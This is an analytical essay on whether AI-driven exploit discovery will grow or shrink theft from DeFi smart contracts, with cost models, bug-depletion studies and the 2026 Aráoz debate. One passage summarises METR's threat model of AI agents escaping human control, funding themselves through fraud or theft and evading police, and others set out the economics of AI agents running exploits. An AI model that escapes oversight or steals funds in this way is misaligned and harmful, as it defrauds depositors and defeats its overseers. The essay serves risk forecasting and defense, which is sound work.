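# Whether exploitable value in decentralized finance shrinks as defenses and AI auditing improve

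## What is exploitable value, and why use theft records to predict what AI agents could earn?

Decentralized finance (DeFi) covers trading, lending and similar services that run as programs on a blockchain, without a bank in between. A blockchain is a ledger stored in full on many computers, and a new entry counts only once enough of them agree on it. The programs, called smart contracts, can hold money and pay it out according to rules in their code. A typical DeFi service, usually called a protocol, consists of several contracts and the people who maintain them.

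People deposit money in protocols to trade or earn interest, and thieves have repeatedly stolen it. The thefts happen on a public ledger, so researchers can date them and put a dollar figure on them, which is rare for crime. Forecasters also use the published counts and sums, here called the theft record, to estimate what AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) could earn by stealing, because there is little direct evidence. How well past thefts by people predict those earnings depends on how the amount a capable thief could steal is changing as code improves and defenders use AI too.

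### How a contract holds money, and how it loses it

On Ethereum, one of the main blockchains for DeFi, a contract is a kind of account. It has an address and a balance like an ordinary account, but code, rather than the holder of a secret key, controls where its money goes. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a guide on Ethereum's website, uses Nick Szabo's comparison to a vending machine, which releases a snack once a customer has paid and made a selection, without a shop assistant having to approve the sale.

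The code is usually public. Its compiled form is stored on the ledger, and many teams also publish the readable source, since depositors want to check the rules and other programmers want to build on them. This openness also lets attackers study the code for as long as they like, as the EEA's *Introduction to Smart Contract Security* (2025), a guide from an industry association, warns. They can also simulate transactions on a private copy of the blockchain before sending anything to the real one, which *SoK* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), a survey of DeFi attacks, lists among an attacker's ordinary abilities.

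A bank can often cancel a fraudulent payment because it keeps the ledger. No single party controls a blockchain's ledger, so none can reverse a transfer once the network has accepted it. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, add that balances belong to addresses rather than named people, which makes a thief hard to trace. But exchanges that swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money can demand identification, and the issuers of some stablecoins (tokens meant to hold a steady price, usually one dollar) can freeze them.

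The rule that prevents anyone from changing past transfers also prevents programmers from changing a contract's code, so by default a team that finds a flaw after launch cannot simply correct it. Ethereum's guide *Smart contract security* describes two workarounds. One is to have users deal with a front contract that holds the balances and passes every request to a second contract containing the logic, which the team can replace. The other is an emergency stop, a switch that blocks certain functions. Both must be built in from the start, and both give power to whoever controls them. A legacy contract, meaning an old or abandoned one that still holds money or permissions, may have neither, or may have an emergency stop that nobody is watching.

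A hypothetical savings pool shows how a flaw can lead to theft. The pool has 100 members with $10,000 each, so its contract holds $1 million and a list of who owns what. The contract should pay a withdrawal request only if it is no larger than the member's own balance, but the programmer mistakenly made it pay any request up to the *pool's* balance. Honest members never notice because they only ask for what is theirs. Then a newcomer deposits $10 and asks for $1 million, and the contract pays because the pool has that much.

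The savings pool theft is a code exploit, which uses a flaw in a contract's logic. An infrastructure compromise targets the keys, staff, suppliers or servers that control the money, and can succeed even if the contract is flawless. Real code exploits tend to be subtler than the savings pool example but work the same way. According to the AI company Anthropic, an attacker withdrew more than $120 million of other users' funds from the exchange Balancer in November 2025 by exploiting code that rounded numbers in the wrong direction.

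A flaw like the pool's is a zero-day until the people who could fix it learn of it. Defenders try to find such flaws before attackers do. Teams pay for audits, which are expert reviews of the code, usually before launch. They also offer bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting a flaw instead of exploiting it. White hats look for flaws to protect the money, and sometimes move it to safety themselves. In AI auditing, defenders use AI models to look for flaws.

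### Four sums that are easy to confuse

Exploitable value is the money that an attacker with given skill and tools could take at a profit. If the savings pool kept $600,000 of its $1 million in a second contract with a correct withdrawal rule, that $600,000 would not count as exploitable value.

Total value locked (TVL), the dollar value of everything on deposit, is still $1 million. The exploitable value is $400,000 for an attacker who can find the flaw for less than that, and zero for everyone else. If the theft happens, the recorded loss will be about $400,000 at that day's prices. The thief's final profit will be smaller, and $250,000 would be a fairly good result. Selling a large amount of a thinly traded token pushes its price down, an exchange may freeze some of the stolen funds, and the thief has to cover the costs of laundering the money and finding the flaw.

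Recorded losses are much smaller than the total value locked (TVL) in DeFi. TVL peaked at $253 billion in December 2021, while Zhou and colleagues counted at least $3.24 billion in losses over the four years to April 2022. Those losses also don't measure how much could have been taken through flawed code. The count includes accidents and stolen keys as well as attacks on faulty logic, and it can't include flaws that nobody used.

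Counting flaws does not measure exploitable value either. Perez and Livshits (2019), in *Smart Contract Vulnerabilities*, followed up 23,327 contracts that six academic projects had reported as vulnerable. Attackers had exploited 1.98% of them, for at most 0.27% of the roughly 3 million ether (Ethereum's currency) at stake. Perez and Livshits (2021) found that most of the remaining ether sat in a small number of contracts that nobody could exploit in practice. *Do Automated Fixes Truly Mitigate Smart Contract Exploits?* (2025) reports successful exploits for only 91 of a standard set of 143 contracts with known flaws. Of the other 52, 30 had flaws that were purely theoretical, because either only the owner could reach the faulty function or using it did no harm.

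Exploitable value is hard to pin down because it depends on the attacker. If searching for exploits becomes cheaper, the savings pool's exploitable value can rise from zero to $400,000 without any change to its code.

### When an attack pays

A contract is worth attacking when

*p × V > C*

where *p* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, *V* is the money at stake and *C* is the cost of the search. Dividing by *p* gives the smallest contract worth a look: *V* must exceed *C/p*. A careful thief would put into *V* only what he expects to keep.

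Suppose, using invented numbers, that a contract holds $50,000 and two attackers do not know whether it has a flaw. One is a skilled person who would spend several weeks searching, at a cost of $20,000 in time, with a 2% chance of stealing the money. The other runs an AI agent that has only a 0.1% chance but costs $3 per contract.

| | Skilled person | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one search | $20,000 | $3 |
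| Chance of success | 2 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected takings from $50,000 | $1,000 | $50 |
| Expected result after costs | loss of $19,000 | gain of $47 |
| Smallest contract worth searching | $1,000,000 | $3,000 |

The person is twenty times as likely to succeed as the agent, but the attempt still isn't worth making. The agent's owner can run it on 10,000 such contracts for $30,000 and expect about ten thefts, worth $500,000 in total. This holds only as long as that many contracts are available and nobody else exploits them first.

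Published estimates give the agent's column some support. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, estimated that if one contract in a thousand has a usable flaw, an attacker breaks even when a successful exploit brings in $6,000, or about $6 per contract scanned. A defender scanning for the same flaws needs $60,000 at stake to break even, which is consistent with a bounty that pays a tenth of the sum it saves. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, measured a cost of $2.39 per case for the best agent in their exploit tests. Every case came from a real past attack, so that figure covers only work on contracts already known to be faulty. An attacker who doesn't know which contracts are faulty must also pay to scan the sound ones.

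The weak point in any such estimate is *p*, because success requires both finding the flaw and getting the money out. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested agents built on models from early 2026 on 22 fresh incidents. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but none of the agents tested on carrying out the thefts completed one. An estimate that used the detection rate for *p* would have been far too high.

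### From past thefts to a forecast

Nobody can observe *p*, *V* and *C* for every contract, so a forecaster may prefer to skip the mechanism and look at the outcomes of similar past cases, a method called reference-class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) divides it into three steps: choose a class of past cases broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, find the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new case in that distribution.

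His illustration comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once worked with a team on a new school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, was then asked how comparable teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and he could think of none that took less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight. The estimate based on comparable teams was much closer than the one based on the project itself.

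The hard part is choosing the reference class. For an AI thief, it could be all cryptocurrency theft, only code exploits, or only exploits of contracts that had passed an audit, and each gives a different yield (what an attacker takes over a period or per attempt). An agent that reads code well but cannot deceive anyone should be compared with code exploits. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that choosing a class is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the method may miss outcomes with no precedent. Both limitations apply to forecasts of what AI agents could steal.

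In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, considered AI agents that escape human control, pay for their own computing power and multiply. METR looked at the size of existing criminal markets to judge whether such agents could earn the income they would need. Its example was business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses by email as a colleague or supplier and gets an employee to send money. METR supposed that agents captured 5% of that fraud. *Small models, big threats* (2026) puts losses from it at $2.9 billion in 2023, so a 5% share would be about $145 million a year.

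The market size in this calculation comes from recorded losses, but the 5% share is an assumption. At 0.5%, the income would be $14.5 million, and at 20% it would be $580 million. The example works as an argument that the money is available, but it is much weaker as an estimate of what agents would earn.

METR kept the threat model in use for at least another year. In its late-2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR named rogue replication as one of two developments to watch for as precursors of an AI takeover. It judged that agents on the current trend were very unlikely to be able to acquire and defend the resources they needed within six months, because they weren't reliable enough to evade police and fraud teams. That six-month period ended in spring 2026. Since then, METR has mainly studied a related danger, agents that run without permission inside AI companies. METR's *Frontier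 Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" of this kind but could not make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents were strong at tasks where success is easy to check, such as finding software flaws, and markedly weaker at stealth and at anticipating opponents. A DeFi thief needs to find software flaws to take the money, and probably also needs some stealth and ability to anticipate opponents to keep it.

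Applying the method to DeFi would mean taking a year's losses from code exploits and assigning some share or multiple of them to AI agents. The result could be too high. Email fraud can recur because a company that paid a false invoice in March will be paying invoices again in April, but a drained contract is empty and a corrected flaw can't be exploited again. If people have already taken the easy money, and defenders now run AI models over new code before it launches, then past losses reflect a supply of exploitable value that no longer exists.

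The estimate could also be too low, because the theft record includes only contracts that people thought were worth searching. People who need $1 million at stake to justify a search do not look at contracts that hold $50,000. Those contracts are missing from the record whether or not their code is sound, and an AI agent that can search each one for $3 could be the first to check them.

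## Who expects the value to shrink, and who expects it to stay large?

On May 26, 2026, Manuel Aráoz wrote on X that he now considered all of DeFi unsafe. He had been privately advising friends and family to withdraw their money, even from Aave, MakerDAO and Compound, long-established lending protocols that many depositors regard as low-risk. His warning started a public argument because he co-founded OpenZeppelin, which audits smart contracts and publishes widely used code libraries for them. He had left the company in 2019, and OpenZeppelin said his view was not its own, as Gizmodo's *Crypto Security Pioneer* reports.

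Aráoz's reasons were that AI coding agents had become "superhuman at finding vulnerabilities" and that defenders must fix every bug while an attacker needs only one. He was writing just after April, when thieves took nearly $630 million from DeFi protocols, the most since hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 (The Block, *OpenZeppelin founder says he now considers 'all of DeFi' unsafe*, 2026).

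### The case for leaving

"Superhuman" goes further than the test results of early 2026, since the best agent in the trial by Peng, Wu and Zhou still missed about a third of the flaws. But such misses leave a defender exposed without stopping an attacker, who needs only one exploitable flaw.

The Balancer theft of November 2025 is a good reason to worry about old and respected protocols in particular, because code can evidently be unsound despite a long record without a theft. Gizmodo notes that the faulty contract had run for years, been through several audits and earned a reputation for being solid.

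Depositors also earn little for taking this risk. Christopher, in *Is DeFi Safe Anymore?*, points to $11.8 billion deposited through the lending protocol Morpho at 2 to 4% a year, where most depositors could lose everything. At 3% interest, a chance of just under 3% a year of losing everything cancels the expected return. AMBCrypto's *‘Not a good take’* puts thefts from DeFi at about $1.45 billion over a year. That is 1% of deposits if TVL is $148 billion, as The Block reports, or 1.8% if it is $80 billion, as AMBCrypto reports. Losses at those rates would take between a third and three fifths of a 3% return. The average depositor was therefore still slightly ahead, but a modest rise in thefts would make Aráoz's advice correct for ordinary savers, even if the great majority of protocols lost nothing.

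Stefanos Chaliasos of zkSecurity, a company that audits cryptographic code, makes a different case for large takings, one that doesn't depend on superhuman agents. In *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, Chaliasos (2026) argues that AI raises the return on attacking small targets. An attacker has to learn an unfamiliar codebase, guess where it might fail, test the guesses and write a working exploit. If AI reduces the work at each stage, an attack that used to take a specialist weeks may take days, and even an unreliable agent can make small protocols worth attacking.

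His best example comes from zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of cryptography that lets someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Few attackers understood code that used these proofs, and it often guarded less money than an ordinary contract, so it had what Chaliasos calls "accidental shelter". The first two known exploits of live zero-knowledge systems came in 2026. White hats used one to rescue about $1.5 million. The other yielded 5 ether, roughly $10,000 at that spring's prices. In both cases the developers had failed to finish a setup step properly, a mistake that Chaliasos says an AI model finds at once with a very simple prompt.

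Chaliasos also cites monthly counts from the security company PeckShield, which recorded 16 hacks in January 2026, around 40 in each of April, May and June, and a record 50 in August. August's losses were only $136 million, about $2.7 million per hack. He concludes that attackers are striking more often for less money each time.

The rise in the number of hacks fits his argument well. The fall in the average is weaker evidence, because two large thefts dominated the spring's losses. In April, the exchange Drift lost $285 million and Kelp DAO, which issues tokens backed by ether, lost $293 million. By The Block's figures, the other 25 exploits that month averaged about $2 million, so the typical theft may have been small all along.

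### The case for staying

Marc Zeller, who founded the Aave Chan Initiative, a group that helps run Aave, called Aráoz's post "a moronic thing to say". Cryptoast's *« Tous les aspects de la DeFi sont dangereux »* gives his full reply in French. Zeller wrote that the codebase caused under 10% of the past year's DeFi problems. He attributed most of them to badly set parameters (such as how much a user may borrow against a given token), collateral that collapsed in value, and poor operational security, meaning careless handling of keys, devices and staff access.

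News outlets disagreed about what Zeller's 10% was a share of. Cryptoast and Gizmodo reported it as a share of problems or issues, while BeInCrypto's *Blockchain Security Expert Warns All DeFi Unsafe as AI Agents Outpace Auditors* reported it as a share of losses. The two can differ greatly, as in April, when the Drift and Kelp DAO exploits were 2 of 27 (7%) but accounted for about 92% of the money lost.

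Aráoz answered that he had never meant only code, and that agents are also superhuman at finding bad parameters, faulty incentives and weak operational security. This is plausible for parameters, since they are usually on the public ledger, where an agent can read them along with the code. It is much less obvious for operational security. The thieves who robbed Drift spent six months deceiving people, which an agent that only reads code could not have done.

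Sam MacPherson, co-founder and chief executive of Phoenix Labs, which develops the lending protocol Spark, made a narrower claim than Zeller's. He wrote that most recent major hacks came from failures of operational security and that "smart contracts of blue chips are quite safe these days". In a June interview for Sandmark's *DeFi Lender Spark Pitches Safety-First Strategy to Investors Concerned by Hacks* (2026), he said his team had operated without a major incident since 2019, first at MakerDAO and then at Spark. He and Chaliasos could both be right, because MacPherson was defending the largest protocols and Chaliasos is mainly worried about small ones.

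The investor Jacob Franek argued that if Aráoz's claim were true, attackers would already have drained the protocols with the most money. But their survival only rules out very high risks. Suppose that ten large protocols each had a 5% chance per month of being emptied. The chance that all ten would last six months is 0.95 to the power of 60, or under 5%, so their survival would count strongly against a risk that high. At 1% per month, the chance that all ten would survive is 55%. Yet 1% per month adds up to 11% per year, nearly four times the level at which a saver earning 3% should withdraw.

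Stani Kulechov, the founder of Aave, and Hayden Adams, the founder of the exchange Uniswap, replied that defenders have the same AI tools as attackers. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin had made this case in the most detail a week before Aráoz's post. In *Vitalik*, Buterin (2026) accepts that AI models will be very good at finding bugs, but he considers this a transitional problem and expects defenders to end up better off than they were before AI.

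Buterin's reason is that software has been getting safer for decades, through better programming languages, better testing and stricter isolation of critical parts. He expects AI to speed this up, especially through formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. Such proofs have existed for nearly 60 years but were too laborious for most programmers to write. AI models can now write them, and the computer rejects any proof that is wrong.

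Buterin expects that AI will, by default, produce a lot of hasty code with more bugs. He thinks software will divide into a small secure core, where programmers use AI to remove bugs, and a less safe edge that gets only the permissions it needs. He expects Ethereum itself to be part of the core. Most of the projects he describes concern the blockchain itself, such as signatures and the rules by which computers agree on the ledger, although he also mentions languages for writing smart contracts. A new lending protocol written in a hurry could run on a perfectly verified Ethereum and still lose its depositors' money. Buterin also lists failures of verified software in which the programmers had proved only part of the code or had forgotten to state an important property.

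### How long would the danger last?

Several people expect the amount taken to rise before it falls. Mitchell Amador, who heads Immunefi, which runs bug bounty programs for protocols, predicts a "vulnerability apocalypse" followed by recovery. He expects three to four dangerous years, or two if defenders adapt fast.

Franek also calls the problem temporary. He expects Anthropic's Mythos model, or one released soon after it, to be about as good at finding exploits as any model will ever be. Programmers could then run it on new contracts before launch and remove nearly everything that a later attacker might find. This works only if progress levels off. If models keep improving, attackers may use newer ones to find flaws that the check before launch missed. Franek leaves out failures that start outside the contract, such as collapsing collateral or false price data.

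Buterin is forecasting further ahead than Amador. In December 2025, according to Binance, he predicted that the saying "bugs are inevitable" would stop being true in the 2030s. Both forecasts could be right even if large thefts occur in 2027 and 2028. An estimate of what AI agents could earn over the next two years depends more on how quickly defenses improve than on how little exploitable value the optimists expect to remain eventually.

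Other security companies take positions between the two camps. The Defiant's *OpenZeppelin Pushes Back After Ex-CTO Declares All of DeFi Unsafe* reports that OpenZeppelin considers the threat real but manageable. Ronghui Gu, the chief executive of the auditing company CertiK, is more pessimistic and says that AI helps attackers find flaws faster. But The Block's *'It's an unfair game'* (2026) reports that CertiK sees attackers turning from contract bugs to operational security and suppliers. Gu thus shares much of Aráoz's pessimism and much of Zeller's view of where thefts happen.

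Almost everyone quoted here has money or reputation at stake. CertiK, OpenZeppelin and zkSecurity sell audits. OpenZeppelin had also just launched an AI-assisted audit subscription, and zkSecurity sells an AI auditing tool. Immunefi's business depends on protocols paying for bug reports. These companies gain if customers believe the danger is serious and paying for protection helps. Zeller, Kulechov, Adams and MacPherson need depositors to feel safe, and Spark markets itself on its safety record. Some critics accused Aráoz of spreading fear to benefit OpenZeppelin, but he had left the company seven years earlier, and telling people to withdraw their money would do little to help a company that audits protocols.

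### Is one bug enough?

Aráoz's point about asymmetry sounds like a proof that attackers must win. For a single protocol it comes close. Suppose a contract starts with *n* flaws, each of which is enough to empty it, and defenders find each flaw with probability *d*, independently of the others. The chance that they miss at least one is

*1 − dⁿ*

An attacker who can search forever will find any flaw that remains and take all the money. If a protocol has ten flaws and its defenders have a 90% chance of catching each one, they still lose about 65% of the time. If they have a 99% chance of catching each one, they lose about 10% of the time.

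Real attackers stop searching when it is no longer profitable. Their searches are also not independent of the defenders' searches. If both sides use the same AI model, attackers will often miss the same flaws as defenders. This protection lasts only until someone attacks with a better model, which may be why Chaliasos calls a three-year-old audit "almost worthless" in most cases, even for code that hasn't changed.

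The total that attackers can take depends on which protocols they break into, so the argument does not establish it. In a hypothetical market, 1,000 protocols hold $10 billion. Ten large ones hold $900 million each, and the other 990 share the remaining $1 billion. Attackers who empty every small protocol and no large one have broken into 99% of the protocols and taken 10% of the money. Attackers who empty a single large protocol get almost as much. One bug per protocol is enough in both cases, but the first outcome would support both Chaliasos and MacPherson, while the second would support Aráoz's warning about the large protocols.

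The asymmetry between attackers and defenders also can't explain by itself why thefts should grow. *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* describes it as a common view of cybersecurity in general, and it was just as true of DeFi in 2020. The new factor is the cost of searching for flaws, which has fallen for attackers and defenders alike. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* points out that when defenders find and repair a flaw, they deny it to every attacker permanently. They lose this advantage with legacy contracts that nobody can repair.

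### What evidence could settle

Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as the supply of bugs. Buterin quotes Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, as saying that defects are finite and that defenders can now find them all, but he also expects AI to produce more buggy code. Which effect is larger in DeFi depends on how fast serious flaws run out in code that people have already searched, and on how many flaws each new contract adds.

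The outcome also depends on who searches the code for flaws first. Anthropic initially gave Mythos only to a limited group of partners, and Gizmodo says companies including the exchange Coinbase reportedly asked for access. A head start of a few months could let the teams behind large protocols repair their code before thieves have an equally good model, but it would do little for a small team that never runs the search.

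Franek argues that timelocks, which delay a change or payment before it takes effect, and circuit breakers, a form of emergency stop, still work against attackers who have found a flaw. Uttam Singh of the infrastructure company Alchemy wants them widely used because he thinks DeFi is too immature to run without them. They help only if someone reacts in time. Chaliasos expects that checking which reported flaws are real will slow teams down most, since AI-generated reports are already flooding bug bounty programs. Records of how long teams take to confirm and repair flaws would show whether he is right.

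The last disagreement is about what counts as DeFi theft. CVJ.CH's *OpenZeppelin-Mitgründer bezeichnet gesamten DeFi-Bereich als unsicher* reports that OpenZeppelin divides the risk into four layers: contract code; keys and signing systems; governance and upgrades; and links to other protocols and blockchains. OpenZeppelin found no bug in Kelp DAO's audited contracts and traced the theft to the configuration of its bridge, the system that moves tokens between blockchains. Depositors lose money either way, but a forecaster estimating what a code-reading agent could steal has to decide whether to count the Kelp DAO theft, which made up nearly half of April's losses.

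## Does finding and fixing bugs use up the supply?

Each flaw that a thief exploits or a defender repairs leaves one fewer to find. But programmers keep writing new code with new flaws, so finding and fixing bugs does not by itself reduce theft. A small illustrative model, in which all the numbers are invented, separates these effects.

### A simple model of the supply

Suppose that new flaws expose *I* dollars a year, and call the exploitable value at any moment *S*. Attackers steal *a × S* dollars a year. Defenders secure *d × S* dollars a year, whether by repairing code or by moving money out of danger. The stock then changes by

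*I − (a + d) × S*

dollars a year, and it settles at the level where this is zero. From then on,

*stock = I / (a + d)*

*yearly theft = I × a / (a + d)*

Let *I* be $400 million, *a* 0.5 and *d* 1.5. The stock settles at $200 million. Each year defenders secure $300 million of the newly exposed money and thieves take the other $100 million. Changing the speed of either side gives these results:

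| | Stock | Yearly theft |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $200 million | $100 million |
| Both sides twice as fast | $100 million | $100 million |
| Only attackers twice as fast | $160 million | $160 million |
| Only defenders twice as fast | $114 million | $57 million |

If AI makes both sides twice as fast, the stock of flawed money halves but theft stays the same, because thieves still reach a quarter of that money first. Kulechov and Adams replied to Aráoz that defenders have the same tools as attackers, which is a reason to think theft won't grow. For theft to fall, defenders have to gain more than attackers do, or *I* has to fall. AI auditing before launch reduces *I*, because a flaw that a team fixes before anyone deposits money puts no money at risk. Halving *I* halves theft, however fast the two sides search.

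Better AI can also add to the stock without any new code. Suppose a new generation of models exposes old, hidden flaws in contracts holding $600 million. The stock jumps from $200 million to $800 million. If both sides keep their old speeds, thieves eventually get a quarter of the extra money, or $150 million, nearly all of it within two years. The outcome changes a great deal if one side adopts the new models first:

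| Theft per year, in millions | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds stay the same | $100 | $230 | $118 | $102 |
| Attackers double at once, defenders quadruple a year later | $100 | $395 | $79 | $57 |
| Defenders quadruple at once, attackers double a year later | $100 | $87 | $58 | $57 |

If attackers go first, theft nearly quadruples and then drops well below its old level, which is roughly the path Amador predicts. A forecaster who had only the first year's figure would badly overestimate the third year's. Theft never rises if defenders go first, even though the same old flaws are found. Over three years, about $330 million less is stolen in that case, which is the argument for giving defenders early access to a model like Mythos.

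The model treats all money in flawed code as equally easy to find, but people find the obvious flaws first, so both speeds should drop as a given piece of code ages. It also assumes theft is spread evenly over the year, when one large protocol can account for most of a year's losses.

### Are bugs sparse or dense?

The assumption that a given piece of code has few enough flaws to use up is harder to defend, and security researchers have long disagreed about it. If flaws are sparse, each repair noticeably reduces what an attacker can find, but if they are dense, a team can fix a hundred and leave attackers with about as many opportunities as before.

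One test is to follow a single release of a program. Its code is fixed, so *I* is zero, and reports of new flaws should decline exponentially. Rescorla looked for this decline in a US government index of known flaws in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). He followed four operating-system releases, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, each with 39 to 111 reported flaws. None showed a statistically significant decline. He also grouped flaws by the year they first appeared, and only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

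He pooled all the data in a way that he expected to exaggerate depletion and estimated a half-life of about two and a half years, but he could not rule out that there was no depletion at all. When he repeated the analysis with only the most serious flaws, the estimated decline was slightly slower.

Rescorla concluded that publishing flaws might do more harm than good, because many users install repairs late and, if flaws are numerous, a criminal would probably never have found the one a researcher reports. This argument applies poorly to upgradeable contracts, whose teams can protect every depositor at once and announce the flaw afterwards, but much better to legacy contracts that nobody can repair.

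Two years later, in *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter found that the supply of flaws was shrinking, which Rescorla had not. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, and dated each flaw from the code history instead of relying on the index. Of the 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 were already in the code when the period began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model fitted to the data implied that people had found about two thirds of the old flaws, leaving roughly 40.

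The decline was slow, though. People took at least 2.6 years to find half of the original flaws in a system that its developers had audited thoroughly before the study began. That pace would not help a DeFi protocol much if thieves searched its code from the first day.

Both studies counted reports, and the number of reports depends on how hard people look. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they could not correct for effort or skill. If researchers lose interest in an old release, reports fall even when many flaws remain. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, studied 292 flaws in Mozilla's software and 21 in the web server Tomcat, and found that the number of people committing repairs rose and fell in proportion to the number of repairs. This could happen because effort drives the count, or because more flaws require more people to fix them.

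Later work supports the idea that the supply of bugs in old code is depleted, but gives little reason to expect new code to be better. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both became safer with age, but later developers did not necessarily write safer code than earlier ones. In the model's terms, *S* fell, but *I* may not have.

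### How often do two people find the same bug?

Another way to estimate the density of flaws is to measure how often people independently find the same one. If a program has *N* equally findable flaws and attackers find *m* of them in a year, the chance that they find any particular one is *m/N*. Attackers who find 20 a year have a 20% chance of finding a given flaw if there are 100, but a 0.2% chance if there are 10,000. Repairing a flaw protects someone only if an attacker would otherwise have found it.

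Early estimates of how often outsiders find the same flaws were low. RAND, a research institute, studied a private collection of secret exploits and found that outsiders discovered about 6% of the flaws in a typical year, and 40% over the collection's 14 years, according to The Intercept (2017). *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) reports that the flaws survived for 6.9 years on average. But RAND could only compare its collection with public flaws. Healey, a Columbia University researcher quoted by The Intercept, objected that people worry about the overlap with other secret collections, held by criminals or foreign governments, which RAND couldn't see.

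Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more overlap in public bug records, with 12.7% overall and 21.9% for Android. In Android and Chrome, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. This clustering is hard to reconcile with Rescorla's simplifying assumption that people find flaws in random order. Thor Lancelot Simon had raised this objection with Rescorla on a mailing list in 2004, saying that in his experience other people tended to find the same bugs as he did. Rescorla replied that nobody had studied the question enough. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used rediscovery in Chromium (the code behind Chrome) and Firefox to measure how hard flaws are to find, and concluded that fixing flaws makes attackers' searches harder.

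AI has made Simon's point much stronger, because many people now search with the same few tools. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reports from April 2026 that open-source projects were being told about the same flaw several days in a row. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the traffic-distribution program HAProxy, said his colleagues were giving up embargoes, which give a project time to repair a flaw before anyone publishes it. Hiding a flaw makes little sense if a common tool will find it again the next day. According to a text quoted on the discussion site Hacker News, OpenAI's Codex Security independently found patterns matching four of six flaws in the network program dnsmasq. In DeFi, an attacker exploited a flaw four days after Anthropic's agent had found it in a test.

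Flaws that common tools can find are effectively sparse for a thief, because everyone who runs the tools gets roughly the same short list. A team that runs them first and fixes what they find removes most of that list. If the team takes a month to act on the results, someone else has probably exploited the flaws by then.

### Did repeated AI searches run dry in 2026?

The best record of repeated AI searches for bugs comes from curl, a free program for transferring data that has more than 20 billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, publishes the bug reports he receives from these searches and how many of the bugs are real.

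By the spring of 2026, AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 repairs in curl in eight to ten months, including a dozen or more confirmed security flaws, according to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos then examined the code, and in May Stenberg announced that it had found one security flaw. AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI code searches, says the announcement set off a wave of new searches. curl's June release repaired 18 security flaws; the previous record was 11, set in 2016. Security.NL's *Curl patcht recordaantal kwetsbaarheden, waaronder 25 jaar oud lek* (2026) adds that one of the 18 had been in the code for more than 25 years.

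The same thing happened in August. On the 24th, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more and that Codex Security's list was empty. AISLE ran its own system and sent in 29 reports. Fort (2026) recounts in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that curl's maintainers confirmed six of them as security flaws within days. Fort was advertising AISLE's product, but the maintainers decided which reports counted as security flaws. An empty list evidently meant that one tool had reached its limit, while a different tool could still find flaws.

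The curl project was still receiving reports in the autumn, about ten a day for several days in late October. Stenberg's weekly note of October 24 (2026) lists thirteen confirmed security flaws awaiting release. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), he wrote that he expected no decrease for several months, and he moved the less serious reports into public view so that more people could help. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent 45 claimed security flaws in one email. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers judged that five were security flaws, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining report described the problem backwards, and its proposed repair would have created the flaw it warned about.

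So people kept finding flaws, but the flaws were minor. All 18 in June were rated low or medium, and AISLE's six in August and Anthropic's five in November were all rated low. In a talk on October 6, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg said that new findings tended to be less serious and that the wave of reports would probably slow eventually. The maintainers had also adopted a stricter standard for what counts as a security flaw, which made November's count somewhat lower than it would otherwise have been.

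Thieves care about serious flaws, and curl's record is consistent with it having few of those left. But programmers had checked curl carefully for decades, so there may never have been many for AI to find. Over 90% of submissions in recent years were rated below "high" anyway. Less thoroughly checked programs seem to have more serious flaws left. In August, AISLE reported six high or critical flaws in the video library FFmpeg, one of them 19 years old. Much of DeFi is probably closer to FFmpeg than to curl, particularly the small protocols that Chaliasos worries about.

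The flood of reports also shows why defenders may not speed up as much as their search tools do. In the model, *d* measures how fast defenders make money safe, so reports waiting in a queue don't raise it. Stenberg's team spends between hours and days on each report. His slides quote an estimate by the company Contrast Security that checking the 3,560 findings from a $315 AI scan of one business application would cost $128,000 in labor. A DeFi attacker gets false alarms too, but can discard many of them by simulating the theft first, and doesn't have to write a safe repair.

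### How new flaws enter DeFi

curl is one program with one group of maintainers. In DeFi, anyone can launch a contract at any time, and Anthropic counted more than nine million new ones on a single blockchain in half a year. This number says little about *I*, because most new contracts never hold much money. A better estimate would multiply the money that moves into new code by the share of it that sits behind a usable flaw. If depositors moved $20 billion a year into new code and 2% of it were exposed, *I* would be the model's $400 million.

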